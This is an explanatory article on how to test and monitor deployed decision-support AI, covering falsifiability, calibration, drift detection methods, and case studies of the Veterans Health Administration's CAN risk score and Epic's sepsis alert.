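# Falsifiability and feedback loops in deployed decision-support AI: detecting when outputs stop matching reality

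## What decision-support AI claims and what would show it wrong

Decision-support AI is software whose output informs a decision made by a person or organisation. Hospitals use it to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and armed forces to list possible targets. The output can be a number, an alert, a ranked list or a page of written advice. Whoever receives it usually has to act before anyone knows whether it is correct, so errors are discovered afterwards or not at all. Discovering them depends partly on falsifiability, meaning that some possible observation would count against the output, and also on feedback loops, which carry information about later events back to the software and the procedures around it.

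American medical law defines decision support more narrowly. In 2016 Congress excluded certain medical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes one condition of the exclusion, which is that the software should let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. Such a review is useful, but a doctor who can follow every step from the blood test to the score still needs data on outcomes to know whether patients with that score go on to fall ill.

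### Four kinds of output

The European Union's AI Act, in its definition of an AI system, gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this definition. A slightly different division works better for testing. It leaves out decisions, because in decision support a person or an organisation makes them. It also separates predictions into claims about what is already true and claims about what will happen, because the two need different evidence.

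A statement about the present concerns a fact that exists when the software produces its output, such as whether a tumour is malignant or an invoice duplicates an earlier one. A more reliable check of the same fact can show the statement to be wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call medical models of this sort diagnostic, and distinguish them from prognostic models, which estimate whether a patient will develop a condition. Because the more reliable check costs money or does harm, an organisation may use it only on cases the software has flagged, and so fail to find the cases the software missed.

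A prediction needs a deadline so that it can be tested. If a school's software predicts that a student will drop out within two years, and the student is still in class after two years, that counts against the prediction. Without the deadline, nothing could count against it, because the student could always leave later.

Recommendations are harder to test than either, since they make a claim about something that did not happen. Suppose the software advises a college to give a student weekly tutoring, the college does so, and the student graduates. This is evidence for the advice only if the student would have dropped out without the tutoring. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in potential-outcomes notation. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with the intervention and an outcome Y(0) without it, but the record contains only one of the two,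 so nobody can observe the difference for an individual. An evaluator can estimate the average difference over many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by comparing a group that received the intervention with a similar group that did not.

To learn whether the software's recommendations improve anything, an organisation has to compare cases with and without them. The cleanest way is to randomly choose a holdout group of cases that staff decide without seeing the output. Raji and colleagues also discuss alternatives to randomisation. An evaluator can compare outcomes before and after the software was introduced, but the difference will also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime. Or the evaluator can compare people just above and just below the score that triggers a flag, but the result applies only to people near that score.

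A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep off the rain. The effects of tutoring or housing support are much less certain and vary from person to person, so an accurate prediction can still lead to a poor recommendation. Suppose one person has a 60% chance of returning to homelessness without support and 55% with it, while another has a 30% chance without support and 10% with it. A perfectly accurate risk score ranks the first person higher, although support reduces the second person's risk by four times as many percentage points. The VI-SPDAT, a tool that many American jurisdictions adopted to set priorities for housing, ranks people by risk in this way. Raji and colleagues accept that an agency may want to help the worst-off first, but they object that agencies make this choice by default when they adopt an existing tool.

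Open-ended advice, the kind a language model writes, mixes all of the above with sentences that no observation could contradict ("monitor closely and consider referral if appropriate"). An evaluator has to separate the claims and test each one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents should state their claims in a form that others can prove wrong, and should supply on request the evidence, tools and criteria behind each conclusion. This works only if the stated reasoning is the actual reasoning, and the paper calls for more than current techniques provide.

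Another approach is the known-answer test, which runs a case with a known correct answer through the system. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) reports such a test on organic-chemistry material, some flawed and some verified as correct. The AI evaluator missed two deviations on its first pass but caught them when a prompt that invoked authority told it to recheck. In a case about units, it found the error but proposed an incorrect calculation as the correction. It also raised speculative concerns about the verified material. These results come from a single run, so they give no error rates, but they show that finding errors and correcting them need separate tests.

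### Refuting a probability

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he started from the asymmetry that one genuine counter-instance refutes a universal law, while no number of favourable cases proves it. He wanted investigators to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, and he objected to psychoanalysis because he could conceive of no human behaviour that would contradict it. A bare "high risk" label has the fault he saw in psychoanalysis because it fits either outcome. If the event doesn't happen, the person can still be said to have been at risk but lucky.

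Putting a number on the risk helps, but a score of 10% is consistent with the event happening or not happening. Popper recognised this difficulty in his own theory. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he argued that no finite set of observations can contradict a probability, since even a very long run of heads from a fair coin is possible, though improbable. (Scores of exactly 0% and 100% are exceptions, because one case can refute them.) Physicists still discard probability estimates that fail. Popper described this as practical falsification and said that it rests on a decision to treat highly improbable events as ruled out, which led him to ask how improbable an event must be to be treated this way.

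An example shows what such a line looks like. Suppose the software gave 1,000 cases a score of 10%. If the score is right and the cases are independent, the expected number of events is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A count of 108 is within the normal range of chance variation, but 130 is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count that high about once in a thousand tries, so it is strong evidence against the score. Any one of those 130 events is almost no evidence by itself, because an event is only 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 13% as it is if the true rate is 10%. The whole record of 130 events in 1,000 cases is about 100 times as likely at 13% as at 10%.

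The same 13% would be unsurprising with 100 cases instead of 1,000, because it comes to 13 events against an expected 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of 9.5 for 1,000 cases also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. If a single outbreak put many of them in hospital, their outcomes will rise and fall together and the real spread will be wider. Someone who checks fifty subgroups every month will eventually find one that is three standard deviations out by chance, which is a good reason to choose the subgroups and the threshold before looking at the data.

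The count of events depends on somebody's judgement. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach under rules and may later overturn. The same applies to ground truth, the answer against which an evaluator judges an output. It may be a date of death in a register or two specialists' reading of a scan, and either can be wrong.

### Measuring a score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of the people with a score of 10% have the event. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people with the event above people without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Two further measures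 apply once an organisation flags everyone above a chosen threshold. Sensitivity is the share of events that the software flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the event.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, but a score needs a reference point, because software that gives everyone the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, does quite well. With a base rate of 10%, one case in ten contributes 0.9² = 0.81 and nine in ten contribute 0.1² = 0.01, for an average of 0.09. That software is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it gives no reason to treat one person differently from another.

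In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 have the event. Of those 100, 80 are in an identifiable group of 200 and 20 are among the other 800.

| Scores given | Events expected (100 occur) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 100 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 40% for the 200, 2.5% for the 800 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| 20% for the 200, 1.25% for the 800 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.076 |

The scores in the bottom row are half what they should be, but the AUROC is the same as in the row above because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The Brier score is also still better than 0.09, so a hospital that looked only at those two columns might miss the error. If the hospital acts on any score above 30%, the halved scores would lead it to act on nobody, while the correct scores would lead it to act on 200 people and reach 80 of the 100 events (a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of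 40%).

Real models go wrong in this way too. Van Calster and colleagues work through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.91, but the number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the total of about 350 implied by the model's scores. With a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, for a sensitivity of 95% and a PPV of 72%. The PPV was this high largely because 49% of the women had malignant tumours. If only 1% had, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a PPV below 3%.

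None of these figures establishes that a hospital should use a model. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUROC guarantees a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how bad each kind of error is. Using a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, which is a medical judgement that statistics cannot settle.

### An easy case, and the terms of a fair test

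Daily weather forecasts are among the easiest predictions to test. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 60 days of the year, it should rain on about 18 of them, and 30 rainy days would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Each forecast can be checked within a day, and new ones are made daily, so evidence accumulates quickly. People rarely dispute rain gauge readings, and rainfall is measured regardless of the forecast. The forecast also doesn't affect whether it rains, though it may change what people do.

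Decision-support AI in hospitals, courts and public offices mostly lacks one or more of these advantages. Outcomes may take years to appear, or be so rare that a thousand cases contain only one or two. The records may hold only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. People also act on the output, sometimes to prevent the event it predicts. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts.

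Even the weather forecast is testable only because somebody has settled what counts as rain, and where, and between which hours. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) asks institutions to do the same for software: to define what they infer from the output, for which population, in what setting, over what period, and what part it plays in the decision. Science has a model for fixing the terms in advance, the Registered Report, which *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) adapts for testing research ideas from language models. Researchers commit themselves, before collecting data, to the results that would confirm their hypothesis and the results that would count against it. For a score that estimates the risk of a return to hospital, the terms might be these:

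- the event: an unplanned admission to any hospital in the region
- the population: adults leaving the medical wards of one named hospital
- the time limit: 30 days from discharge
- the data source: the regional admissions register, because the hospital's own files would miss patients who went elsewhere
- the comparison: the base rate alone, and the discharge nurse's own estimate
- the result that triggers a change: fewer than 72 or more than 128 readmissions among 1,000 patients with a score of 10%, which is three standard deviations either way

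These terms test whether the score predicts readmissions. If the hospital also claims that showing nurses the score prevents readmissions, it needs a holdout group.

Organisations seem most likely to leave out the threshold at which they would restrict or withdraw a system. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that every deployment needs thresholds declared in advance, a named person who can restrict or withdraw the system, and a record of how long that person takes to act. They cite a review of documents for FDA-approved AI devices, which found that only 9.0% included a prospective study of performance after release. They also argue that permission should cover a particular use, not a model in general. Their evidence is a field experiment in which management consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct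 answer on one beyond the AI's abilities. Even for the same use, a test result can become outdated because of drift, which is a change after deployment in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them.

### Errors, decisions and loops

A bad outcome after someone uses decision-support AI does not by itself show that the software was wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and Zhou, 2025) separates the prediction, the final decision and the outcome, and each can fail without the others. ADNEX flagged 164 women whose tumours were benign. For any of them who then had extensive surgery, the outcome was bad, but the decision may still have been sound, given a threshold that allows up to nine such operations for each necessary one. Nor does a benign tumour make a predicted 15% probability of malignancy wrong. The error was in the total, because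 the scores implied about 80 fewer malignant tumours than there were. A patient can also do well after a mistaken score if a doctor overrules it, and the mistake then leaves no trace unless someone keeps the score on file.

A correcting loop uses outcomes to find errors and then change the system or the procedure. Van Calster and colleagues carried out the technical part for ADNEX. They compared scores with outcomes, found the shortfall, and refitted the scores to the new data, which brought stated and observed frequencies closer together. Refitting of this kind cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps patients in the same order of risk. In a working hospital, the loop corrects an error only if someone stores each output, obtains the outcome, matches the two, and reports the result to a person with the authority to change something, and the change then reaches the staff who use the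 score.

In a self-confirming loop, the system's outputs produce data that appear to support those outputs. For example, a city might use a score to decide which restaurants its hygiene inspectors visit. Inspectors find violations only where they go, so nearly all recorded violations would come from restaurants with high scores. If the city then trained the next version on those records, the same restaurants would score higher still. The records would look much the same whether the original score was good or worthless. To tell the difference, the city would have to inspect some restaurants chosen at random.

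## The Veterans Health Administration's risk score: detecting a change in accuracy

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is the largest health system in the United States. Every week its software calculates Care Assessment Needs (CAN) scores for more than 5 million veterans in primary care. *Frailty Trends in an Older Veteran Subpopulation* (Bhalla and Fawcett, 2023) describes version 2.5. Statistical models use a veteran's age, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and recent use of health services to estimate the probability of hospitalisation, of death, and of either one, within 90 days and within a year. The software converts each of the six probabilities into a percentile from 0 to 99. Care teams use the percentiles to decide who may need extra attention. One planning tool, described in *A Novel Primary Care Planning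 Informatics Tool Informed by Data-Driven Multimorbidity Grouping*, shows each team its patients who reached the 90th percentile at any time in the past year.

A score of 95 means only that a veteran's risk is higher than that of about 95% of the others. If veterans with high scores had no more events than veterans with low ones, that would count against the ranking, but a general fall in hospital admissions would not. People who use CAN also attach probabilities to the percentiles, and these are easier to refute. Bhalla and Fawcett give a one-year probability of hospitalisation between 32.2% and 36% for a score of 95. If only 20% of veterans with that score were hospitalised within a year, the stated probability would be wrong, even though the ranking could still be right.

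### What the 2025 study found

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tests the VHA's score for predicting hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The model's developers fitted it to records from 2016, and the VHA deployed it in January 2019. The researchers applied the original coefficients to the records of every veteran in primary care in December of each year from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had been hospitalised or died by the following March. This gave them 27,787,152 observations of 7,215,711 veterans. Three of the five Decembers came before deployment, so the study partly reconstructs how the model would have performed.

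A veteran counted as flagged if their risk score was at the 90th percentile or above, a threshold that several VA operations use. Between the first December and the last, the PPV (the share of flagged veterans who had an event) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false-positive rate (the share of veterans without an event whom the model flagged) rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. In a population this large, that rise meant 18,288 more false positives. The AUROC was stable, but predicted probabilities no longer matched observed frequencies among the veterans at highest risk.

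The change also affected a measure that several VA offices use to judge the quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. The researchers' version of this measure hardly moved, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who received palliative care, the share with no hospitalisation or death within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, though some of them may have stayed out of hospital because of that care. An official who looked only at the share receiving palliative care would not have known that it described a different group of patients.

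Kolla and colleagues then checked whether changes in the model's inputs had caused the loss of performance. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and several laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers refitted the model to the 2016 data without these inputs, but the loss did not shrink on any measure, whether they removed the inputs all at once or one category at a time.

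### Working through the tables

The study's tables contain enough data to explain why. The sensitivities and the middle three PPVs below come from its published percentages of true and false positives and negatives.

| Scores from December | Recorded events | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
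| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

Because a percentile is a rank, about 10% of veterans are always at 90 or above, however healthy or ill the whole population is. With a fixed share flagged, the PPV depends on only two other numbers:

PPV = sensitivity × event rate ÷ share flagged

For December 2016 this gives 48.4% × 3.76% ÷ 10%, or 18.2%, which matches the study's figure apart from rounding. If only the event rate changes, to 2.97%, the result is 14.4%. The actual figure was 14.3%, so the lower event rate accounts for almost all of the fall in PPV.

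The drop in the event rate would have lowered even a perfect model's PPV. With 10% of veterans flagged and 2.97% having events, the highest possible PPV is 29.7%, down from 37.6% in 2016. To keep its PPV at the 2016 level, the model would have had to find 61% of the events instead of 48%, which nobody should expect after it lost some of its inputs. When the number of flagged veterans is fixed, each fewer event among them means one more false positive. Even if sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, the lower event rate would have produced about 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives.

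Overall accuracy, the share of veterans whom the model classified correctly, was 89.87% in both the first year and the last, so monitoring it would not have detected a change. Accuracy is also a poor measure for uncommon events, because a model that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020.

The model's ranking of veterans by risk remained accurate, but its predicted probabilities became too high. In the first three years, the average predicted risk was within about a tenth of a percentage point of the recorded event rate. For December 2020, the average prediction was 3.7% and the recorded rate was 2.97%, a difference of about 40,000 events among 5.49 million veterans. If outcomes were independent, the standard deviation of the event count would be less than 450, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

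Sensitivity fell by 2.2 percentage points between the last two Decembers, which Kolla and colleagues equate to 3,534 fewer high-risk veterans identified. Their confidence interval for the change just includes zero, but they note that it is wider than the true interval because they calculated it from samples of 1 million people. The fall is probably real, but it began from the highest value of the five years, and the final figure is close to those of 2016 and 2017.

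The VHA could refit the scores to recent outcomes (recalibration), as Van Calster and colleagues did for ADNEX. This would correct the overestimate but leave every veteran's percentile unchanged, so, as Kolla and colleagues recognise, it may not suit a percentile score. A care team with time for a fixed number of patients should still see the same ones, although fewer of them will have an event. However, a manager deciding whether the programme is worth its cost needs the new PPV.

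### Fewer events or fewer records

Most of the combined outcome is hospital use, so the fall in events can't show that veterans were healthier. *Predicting risk of hospitalization or death among patients receiving primary care* (2013), which presented the original models, reports 90-day rates of 2.7% for hospitalisation and 0.7% for death.

In 2020 hospital admissions fell while deaths rose. VA hospitals admitted an estimated 42% fewer patients between March and April, according to *Preventive Cardiology in the Digital and COVID-19 Era*, as many people stayed away for fear of infection. *Excess Mortality Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health System* (Weinberger, Rose and colleagues, 2023) estimated that deaths among active users of VA care from April to December were 18% higher than expected. *Healthcare System Resilience and Adaptation*, a preprint by Brownell, Inkelas and colleagues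 (2025), found that among 210,535 veterans with heart failure, the monthly hospitalisation rate fell by about 45% and the death rate rose by about 20% when the pandemic began.

At the rates in the original study, a 20% drop in hospitalisations would lower the combined rate of hospitalisations and deaths from 3.4% to about 3.0%, even if deaths rose by 18%. A flagged veteran who had a heart attack, stayed at home to avoid the virus and survived would also count as a false positive, although the model was arguably right about the illness.

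But the pandemic probably explains only part of the fall. Most of the drop had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up ended in March 2020. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. A 42% fall in admissions over the last three of those thirteen weeks would lower the total by about a tenth, but recorded events were down by a fifth from the year before. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018 to look for gradual change, and 2019 with 2020 to look for the effect of the pandemic. Neither comparison covers the change from 2018 to 2019, when the PPV fell by 2.7 percentage points, about twice as much as in the following year.

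One possible reason is that veterans went to other hospitals. *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* found that veterans used VA hospitals less and community hospitals more as their access to outside care widened, and predicted that another law, passed in 2018, would strengthen the trend. Hahn, Naiditch and colleagues (2025), in *Intensive Care Unit Admissions Purchased or Delivered by Veterans*, found that between 2019 and 2023 veterans' intensive-care admissions fell by 21.3% in VA hospitals and rose by 46.8% in community hospitals. If the CAN outcome includes only VA stays, a veteran admitted to a community hospital is counted as not hospitalized. *Use of General Primary Care, Specialized Primary Care, and Other Veterans Affairs* describes the risk in an earlier version of CAN as "VHA hospitalization", which suggests that outside stays may not count.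 Kolla and colleagues don't specify which stays they included, so this explanation remains a guess, but the VHA could test it by adding the community admissions it pays for and seeing whether the drop disappears.

### Three kinds of drift

In discussions of drift, X usually stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome. Input drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that reach the model. Base-rate drift is a change in P(Y), the share of cases with the event. Drift in the relation is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the event for cases with the same inputs. Statisticians often call these covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift, respectively.

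*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two of them with an imaginary model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age alone. If the hospital starts to receive more young adults, the inputs drift harmlessly, because the training data included many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. If it starts to receive many patients much older than any in the training data, the inputs also drift, but the model may fail on these patients. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the relation between age and risk changes, because a child of a given age now has a higher risk than before.

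The three overlap. The base rate is the average, over everyone, of the probability of an event given their inputs:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|x) P(x)

The base rate therefore can't change unless the inputs or their relation to the outcome changes too. Having fewer events accounts for the arithmetic of CAN's falling PPV, but the drop in events must itself come from at least one of those changes.

The scores from December 2018 and December 2019 have the same mean, median and spread, to the precision that Kolla and colleagues report, so the predicted risk was the same overall for both populations. The rate of recorded events nevertheless fell from 3.89% to 3.13%. Veterans with similar scores had become less likely to have a recorded hospitalisation or death, so the relation between scores and recorded outcomes had changed, whether because of the veterans' health, their choice of hospital or the record-keeping.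 Most of the input drift in the study took place between December 2019 and December 2020, but the predicted rate was about 25% above the recorded rate in both years.

### Monitoring once outcomes are known

The outcomes for December 2019 were complete by the end of March 2020, and a routine check could have found the fall in events within weeks. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025. They don't report whether VHA staff noticed the change at the time or altered anything because of it. They mention a newer version, CAN 3.0, but did not test it.

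The simplest such check is a control chart, a method from factory quality control. Staff plot a measure at regular intervals and draw limits three standard deviations above and below its normal value. Suppose a clinic flags 200 patients a month and its normal PPV is 18.3%. The expected number of events among those patients is 36.6, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the lower limit is 20.2. If the PPV drops to 14.3%, the expected number falls to 28.6, still well inside the limits. Only about one month in twenty will then have 20 events or fewer, so staff will wait about 20 months, on average, for a count below the lower limit.

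A CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is faster for small, lasting changes because it adds up the evidence from month to month. In this clinic, a drop to 14.3% means a shortfall of 8 events a month. The monitor takes each month's shortfall below 36.6, subtracts an allowance of half that size (4 events), and adds the result to a running total that can never go below zero. Ordinary months pull the total down and bad months push it up. An alarm sounds when the total passes 20. One possible run after the drop looks like this:

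| Month | Events among 200 flagged | Below the chart's limit of 20.2? | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | No | 2.6 |
| 2 | 27 | No | 8.2 |
| 3 | 31 | No | 9.8 |
| 4 | 25 | No | 17.4 |
| 5 | 29 | No | 21.0 (alarm) |

On average, this CUSUM takes about six months to detect the drop. Both methods would give a false alarm less than once in fifty years if nothing changed.

The choice of measure is at least as important as the choice of chart. A chart of CAN's PPV would have raised an alarm in 2020, although the model ranked veterans about as well as before. A chart of sensitivity would have shown that the ranking was intact. The ratio of recorded to predicted events fell from 1.0 to 0.8, so charting it as well would have shown that the probabilities were too high. The VHA can chart sensitivity because it has records on veterans whom the model did not flag, but many organisations lack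 records on the cases their models don't flag.

Charts and CUSUMs still raise false alarms eventually, and repeating an ordinary significance test makes the problem worse. If an analyst tests each month's data at the 5% level for five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Researchers have developed sequential tests that remain valid however often an analyst checks the results.

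Prinster and colleagues build on one of these, the conformal test martingale, which works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with past cases whose outcomes are known and measures how far each prediction was from the actual outcome. When a new outcome arrives, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of cases with an error at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

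A gambler who starts with $1 could bet on each p-value before it appears. One such bet multiplies her money by 1.5 − p, so she gains when p is below 0.5 and loses when it is above. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is exactly 1 and she can't expect to make money. But if the model's errors grow, small p-values become common and her winnings compound. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn her $1 into 1.4¹⁴, or about $111.

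If nothing has changed, the probability that her money ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. An organisation that raises an alarm only when her $1 has grown to $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks every hour for decades.

This test detects any change, including harmless ones. The gambler can also bet on large p-values, so her wealth can grow when the errors become smaller. Prinster and colleagues deal with harmless input drift by reweighting past cases to resemble current ones. If patients are now younger, young patients from the past count for more. They also run a second martingale on the inputs alone. When both raise an alarm, the likely cause is input drift too severe for reweighting to correct. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes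 has changed.

One experiment introduced a harmless difference between the earlier and later cases in data from an American survey of medical spending. The ordinary test raised an alarm and the reweighted one did not. When the relation changed, the reweighted test took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, depending on the dataset. An older method that tracks the error rate directly took 537 to 803 under the same 1% limit. Under a looser standard that fixes the average time between false alarms, the advantage was smaller, and on bicycle-rental data it disappeared (156 cases against 154).

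Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory. The guarantee holds only if a new case doesn't depend on the order of the cases before it, though it may depend on which cases they were. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. The researchers give a counterexample with three observations and report that the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

A difference of a few hundred cases would hardly matter for the VHA, because more than 160,000 veterans had an event after the December 2020 scores alone. The main delay would be the 90-day wait for complete outcomes.

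### Monitoring before outcomes arrive

At any time, outcomes are incomplete for the twelve or thirteen most recent weekly runs of CAN. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait for outcomes the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they didn't make, and can last years for some medical outcomes.

Some of the evidence arrives before the 90 days are over. The VHA could count hospitalisations and deaths in the first 30 days after each run and compare them with the 30-day counts for the same run in earlier years. It shouldn't compare them with completed 90-day counts, or every recent run would appear to have too few events. Late paperwork would also make recent counts look too low, so the counts from earlier years should include only events staff had recorded by day 30.

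The most common substitute for outcomes is a measure of input drift. Banks often use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which divides an input into categories and compares their shares at two times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the share of patients with a telephone consultation rises from 10% to 30%, those with one contribute 0.2 × ln(3) to the PSI and those without contribute −0.2 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9), for a total of 0.27. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, but Solozobov points out that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rate. A significance test is no better at this scale, because among 5.5 million veterans a two-week difference in average age would be highly significant but of no practical importance.

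Many shifts in an input are harmless because the model barely uses that input or predicts the newly common cases as well as the old ones. Inputs that record contact with the health service are especially likely to shift without a change in anyone's health. Bhalla and Fawcett warn that extra care may benefit a veteran but raise the CAN score, because the model counts visits.

Confidence-based performance estimation estimates accuracy by assuming that the scores are calibrated and using them in place of the missing outcomes. If 1,000 flagged patients have an average score of 18%, the expected number of events among them is 180, and the estimated PPV is 18%. Estimated sensitivity is the sum of the flagged patients' scores divided by the sum of all patients' scores. The method can work well when the mix of patients changes but the relation between predictors and outcomes does not, because the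 scores then reflect the change in risk.

This method would have failed on CAN in December 2019. The average score was 3.9%, as it had been a year earlier, so the method would have predicted an event rate of 3.9%, but the actual rate was 3.13%. Its estimate of the PPV would have barely changed, while the true PPV dropped by 2.7 points. Monitoring the distribution of scores would also have missed the drop. The average differed from the previous year's by less than 0.02 standard deviations, and Kolla and colleagues' threshold for a marked shift in an input was 0.1. Individual inputs may have shifted in ways that cancelled out in the score. In the following year, the inputs did shift and an input monitor would have raised many alarms, but the PPV fell by only half as much as it had the year before.

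No method of monitoring without outcomes can avoid this limitation. Suppose two hospitals have patients with the same distribution of inputs, and therefore of scores. At one, the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, while at the other a new treatment has halved the risk for every type of patient. A monitor without outcomes receives data with the same distribution from both hospitals, so it must raise alarms equally often at both. If it gives a false alarm in 1% of unchanged hospitals, it will detect the change in only 1% of changed ones. Anyone who claims to do better is assuming that harmful changes also affect the inputs, and only outcomes can show whether that is true.

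Solozobov's experiment illustrates this with about 590,000 card transactions. He introduced several kinds of drift and simulated a delay of 30 to 180 days before the fraud labels arrived. His combination of label-free measures detected every case of input drift and mixed drift, but missed the change in the relation between inputs and fraud when the inputs stayed the same. The experiment is a simulation, reported in a preprint by a single independent researcher. His test design guaranteed the miss, and the perfect detection rate applies to shifts that he chose and introduced himself.

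Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large Russian healthcare organisation, none of which anyone retrained or adjusted during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in discrimination. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, while checks based on outcomes could not be run until staff completed the records. The decline was also more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. This gives hospitals a reason to count missing and late inputs, which takes little effort and needs no outcomes. But four anonymous systems in one organisation can't establish how often such a warning would be false, and a change like CAN's in 2019 might occur without any missing data.

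There is little evidence of this kind for monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of those 78 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring on a live system.

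## The Epic sepsis alert: when acting on a warning changes the outcome

A weekly score that ranks 5 million veterans probably changes the outcome for few of them, but a sepsis alert on a hospital ward is useful only if it changes outcomes. Early treatment of sepsis can save lives, so staff should respond to an alert quickly. If the treatment works, the patient may never develop the illness the software predicted, and the alert will then look like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

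One of the most widely used sepsis alerts comes from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to about 40% of the American hospital market. Epic released the first version of the underlying model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which an alert appears. An alert is a prediction that the patient is likely to develop sepsis during the stay. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, so a much lower figure at a customer's hospital would be evidence that the model performs worse than reported. Epic shares the model's details with its customers, so researchers at hospitals already using the model were best placed to test it.

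### The Michigan validation

The University of Michigan's hospital was one of these customers. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients there. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alert appeared in 18% of hospitalisations (about 7,000) but missed 67% of those with sepsis (about 1,700), a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis (the PPV), compared with 7% of all hospitalisations.

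Epic and the researchers measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. His team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definition. But the Michigan figure is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because a warning is of little use once a clinician has acted.

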